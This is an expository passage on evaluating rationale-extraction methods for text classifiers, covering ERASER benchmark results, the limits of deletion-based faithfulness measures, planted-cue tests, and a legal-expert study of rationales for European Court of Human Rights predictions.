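Before the ERASER benchmark, researchers tested rationales on different datasets with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets in a common format, each with labels and human rationales. In the table, length is the average number of words and punctuation marks per text. Agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

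| Dataset | Question | Length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment significantly increase, decrease or not affect an outcome? | 4,761 | – |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article yes or no? | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the source support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
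| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which answer to a common-sense question is right? | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither? | 16 | 0.74 |

For three of the datasets (Evidence Inference, BoolQ and the film reviews), annotators had marked enough evidence to support the label but not necessarily all of it, so a model that picked different but equally good evidence would lose points. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected complete highlights for some or all of the test texts in these three.

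Agreement with these highlights measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because the highlights are the same whatever the classifier relied on. The benchmark's own results show that the two can differ. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words in several ways for the same trained classifier, so any differences within a column below come from the scoring. Agreement here measures how well a method ranks the words people marked above the other words.

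| | Film reviews | MultiRC | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, attention | 0.417 | 0.244 | 0.235 |
| Agreement, LIME | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.291 |
| Agreement, random order | 0.259 | 0.186 | 0.244 |
| Comprehensiveness, attention | 0.129 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Comprehensiveness, LIME | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Comprehensiveness, random order | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.034 |

On film reviews and MultiRC, attention agreed with people more than LIME did, but removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing attention's. On MultiRC, removing attention's top words had barely more effect than removing random ones. A developer who chose between the two methods by their agreement with people would have picked the one that was worse at identifying the words the classifier relied on.

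For systems with a selector, DeYoung and colleagues reported only how well the rationales agreed with human ones. On FEVER, the 2016 design, trained without human rationales, reached a classification F1 of 0.72 although its rationales had no overlap with the human ones. Its predictor therefore relied on something other than the evidence people had marked.

DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that their measures are the best. They published the test data partly because they thought the choice of measures was still open.

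### The trouble with deleting words

Measuring sufficiency or comprehensiveness means running the classifier on text with words deleted. What remains is often ungrammatical and unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A fall in confidence may then mean that the deleted words were important, or only that the classifier performs poorly on fragments.

In an example from Kamp and colleagues, people had highlighted "the greatest family-oriented" in a film-review excerpt. The classifier was more confident in a positive label for that fragment than for the full sentence. They interpret the other words as noise that pulled the classifier away from the right label. The higher confidence could also be an odd response to a fragment that doesn't form a sentence, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

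A common alternative to deleting words is to replace them with a neutral marker. Kamp and colleagues found that both methods gave similar average scores, so the choice between them seems minor. The choice of classifier has a much larger effect. On the same human highlights, BERT's sufficiency scores were positive across the tasks, meaning that its confidence tended to fall when it received only the highlights. ModernBERT's scores were negative overall, meaning that its confidence tended to rise. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the models may react differently when connecting words are missing. If so, the scores partly measure how well a classifier handles broken sentences.

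Comparing rationales for the same classifier avoids some of this problem, especially when the baseline is a random selection of the same number of words. It doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because removing a connected phrase damages the text differently from removing the same number of scattered words.

Another approach, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to remove the top-scoring words from all the texts, retrain the classifier and measure how much its accuracy falls. This avoids testing the classifier on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. But the new classifier may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If a review says both "tedious" and "dull" and the original relied only on "tedious", removing that word could leave the retrained classifier just as accurate, and the correct rationale would get a bad score.

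### Tests with planted cues

The difficulty with all these measures is that nobody knows what the classifier relied on. Experimenters can get around this by planting a cue. They might add a meaningless word to the training texts and set the labels to match it, then check that adding or removing the word changes the trained classifier's predictions. A good extraction method should then include that word in the rationale, and experimenters can test this without anyone judging what counts as evidence.

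Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that many explanation methods failed to identify features the model was known to use. Zhou and colleagues also found that selectors sometimes chose words known to have no influence on the label, which they attributed to the difficulty of training, particularly with sampled gradients. Jethani and colleagues used artificial data that also had a known answer, and the methods they compared with their own often left out the feature that controlled which evidence mattered.

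Rationales were more informative in the punctuation experiments of Chang and colleagues, where the selector trained with the 2016 objective usually kept the planted mark. The system classified reviews poorly, but anyone who looked at its rationales would have noticed that it relied on the mark. Selection can therefore expose a spurious cue, provided the selector includes the cue in the rationale and doesn't just use it to choose other words.

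Finding a planted cue is encouraging but limited evidence that a method works on ordinary texts, because a single artificial word that decides the label is easy to find. Real predictions usually depend on many words at once, and the same method may still miss a combination such as "not" and "gripping". Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find one decisive word is unlikely to do better when the evidence is spread across several.

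### Legal experts and human-rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* tests rationales from a classifier that uses the facts of a case to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a state violated a person's rights.

The study first needed a new dataset, because the existing ones contained serious errors. In the training set of one earlier dataset, 3,549 cases were labelled "no violation", but the Court had reached that finding in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning that the Court had never considered whether there was a violation. The new dataset has 1,573 cases without a violation and 15,221 with one, and the experiments used equal numbers of both. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, reached an F1 score of 0.77.

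The researchers extracted rationales with the two methods described earlier, Brinner and Zarrieß's optimized mask and Chrysostomou and Aletras's flexible choice for each text. They adapted the flexible method to give several continuous passages per case, each with at least five word pieces and at most 2.5% of the text.

The table shows some of the results. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rescaled as in Chrysostomou and Aletras, and higher is better for both.

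| | Random | LIME | Attention | Flexible choice | Optimized mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 on the rationales alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 with the rationales removed (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The abstract describes the faithfulness scores as strong. That is reasonable for the optimized mask, although the method optimizes almost directly for both qualities the scores measure. But the flexible method's sufficiency is barely above the score for random words.

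The random column also shows that the classifier performs poorly on damaged texts. Removing random words lowered its confidence almost half as much as removing everything, and its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.54, close to chance on a balanced dataset. Which method is best also depends on the measure. The optimized mask has the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but plain attention gives the highest F1 on rationales alone. When the researchers removed equal shares of each text and retrained the classifier, attention did best, and the flexible method beat the optimized mask.

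For the human evaluation, the researchers chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. Five concerned the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five the right to private and family life (Article 8). One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts and highlighted what supported the finding. Another, Expert B, then received three sets of highlights for each case without the surrounding text, one from Expert A and one from each of the two extraction methods. Expert B decided whether each of the 30 sets as a whole supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

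The flexible method's rationales failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the optimized mask's failed both in seven. The extracted rationales were often fragments such as "stated that, based" or a string of numbers and dates. Expert B wrote of the flexible method's rationales for *Malayevy v. Russia*, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." Expert B found Expert A's highlights far more sufficient, although they contained fewer words than the optimized mask's (3,959 against 5,183 in total). Expert A had mostly marked whole paragraphs or long passages that kept events in order.

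The title refers to experts, but one person made all the judgements in the main evaluation, so there is no measure of agreement for those judgements. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines over twelve pilot cases, and they also judged individual passages in a training round on five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.73 for the optimized mask and 0.53 for the flexible method. They judged only 13 of 159 passages from the optimized mask and 8 of 170 from the flexible method to be supportive. The researchers dropped this test from the main study because single passages gave so little indication of the outcome.

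Ten cases judged by one lawyer are enough to show that these rationales would be of little use to that lawyer, but not enough to rank the two methods. Expert B could probably also tell whole paragraphs from machine-made fragments, so the comparison with Expert A was hardly blind.

The result has two possible explanations. The classifier may rely on dates, names and turns of phrase that have no legal significance, in which case the rationales correctly exposed a bad classifier. Or it may rely on something sensible that these methods cut into unreadable pieces. Expert B noted that some highlights stopped just before or after a crucial term, which favours the second explanation for at least some passages. Showing the lawyer the full sentence around each fragment would help to separate the two, because if the sentences made good legal sense, the fragments were the problem.

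The researchers also tried replacing Expert B with a language model. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, agreed best, with a kappa of 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support when given no examples. The 95% interval for sufficiency is wide, from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma 2 scored below zero on both. These are open models from 2024, so the figures don't show how well current models would do.

### Convincing, faithful or useful

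Expert B judged how well the highlights supported a result already known to be correct. Strout and colleagues asked people which highlights better supported a label, and Jain and colleagues asked them to work out the label from an extract. These tests all measure how convincing or informative the words are, but a reader deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs a way to notice when it is wrong.

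Sun treats utility as a separate quality, meaning how much an explanation helps people achieve their goal, such as making more accurate decisions or relying on a model only when they should. A convincing rationale can reduce utility. If a model labels a mixed review "positive" and highlights only the praise, the reader sees good evidence for a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call it an ethical problem to train models to produce plausible explanations. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system trained for plausibility learns to persuade them that the decision is right, even when it isn't.

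To test whether rationales are useful, researchers could give people a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions, show some of them rationales and others only the labels, and compare how many errors each group catches. Showing a third group randomly chosen words would help them tell whether the content of the rationale matters or whether any highlighting makes people read more carefully. They should also report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, since a rationale that makes people agree with the model more often will help when the model is right and harm when it is wrong.

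### Which tasks suit extraction

Extraction works best when a few words or sentences justify the label on their own, such as an opinion in a review, a name, an error message or a sentence that directly refutes a claim. The reader can then judge from the passage whether the label follows.

Rationale extraction works badly when the label depends on something missing from the text. The original FEVER data has three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. ERASER includes only the first two. No passage can show that a source lacks the necessary information, so a reader would have to check all of it. In e-SNLI, the corresponding label is "neutral", for sentences that neither imply nor contradict each other. For this label, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, while for a contradiction they had to highlight at least one word in each. This rule gave them something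 to highlight in neutral pairs, but it also meant that the label could be inferred from where the highlights were.

Labels such as "not hate speech" have a milder form of the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a selector can signal such a default class by selecting no words typical of the other classes. The predictor would correctly choose the default, but the reader would see a few unremarkable words presented as the reason.

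Counting is difficult in a different way because the rationale has to include every relevant mention. If the question is how many witnesses appear in a report, the reader can check that the highlighted witnesses are there, but has to read the whole report to check that there are no others. A rationale that leaves out one mention is misleading, even if every highlighted word is relevant.

Other labels depend on how parts of a text relate to each other. In Sun's example, a claim and a source both name someone called Rodney. The evidence is the match between the two mentions, and highlighting each "Rodney" separately doesn't show that the model compared them. Sun therefore distinguishes ordinary highlights from explanations that score pairs of words or passages. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly doubt that a summary of the input is relevant to tasks that compare two texts, such as natural language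 inference.

Some judgements rest on the whole text. One of the ten human-rights cases, *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, concerned the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. The applicant filed a civil action on 30 March 1999, and the court gave its judgment on 4 February 2003, after repeatedly adjourning hearings because the defendant was absent. The two dates give the length of the delay, but whether it was reasonable depends on everything that happened between them. A short extract can point a lawyer to the important dates, but she would still need the full account to decide whether the prediction was right.

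Finally, the reason for a label may lie outside the text. Common-sense questions like those in CoS-E depend on knowledge that the question doesn't state, so highlighting can show which words of the question matter but not the fact that connects them to the answer. A free-text explanation can state that fact, but the reader then has to check whether it is true and whether the model used it.
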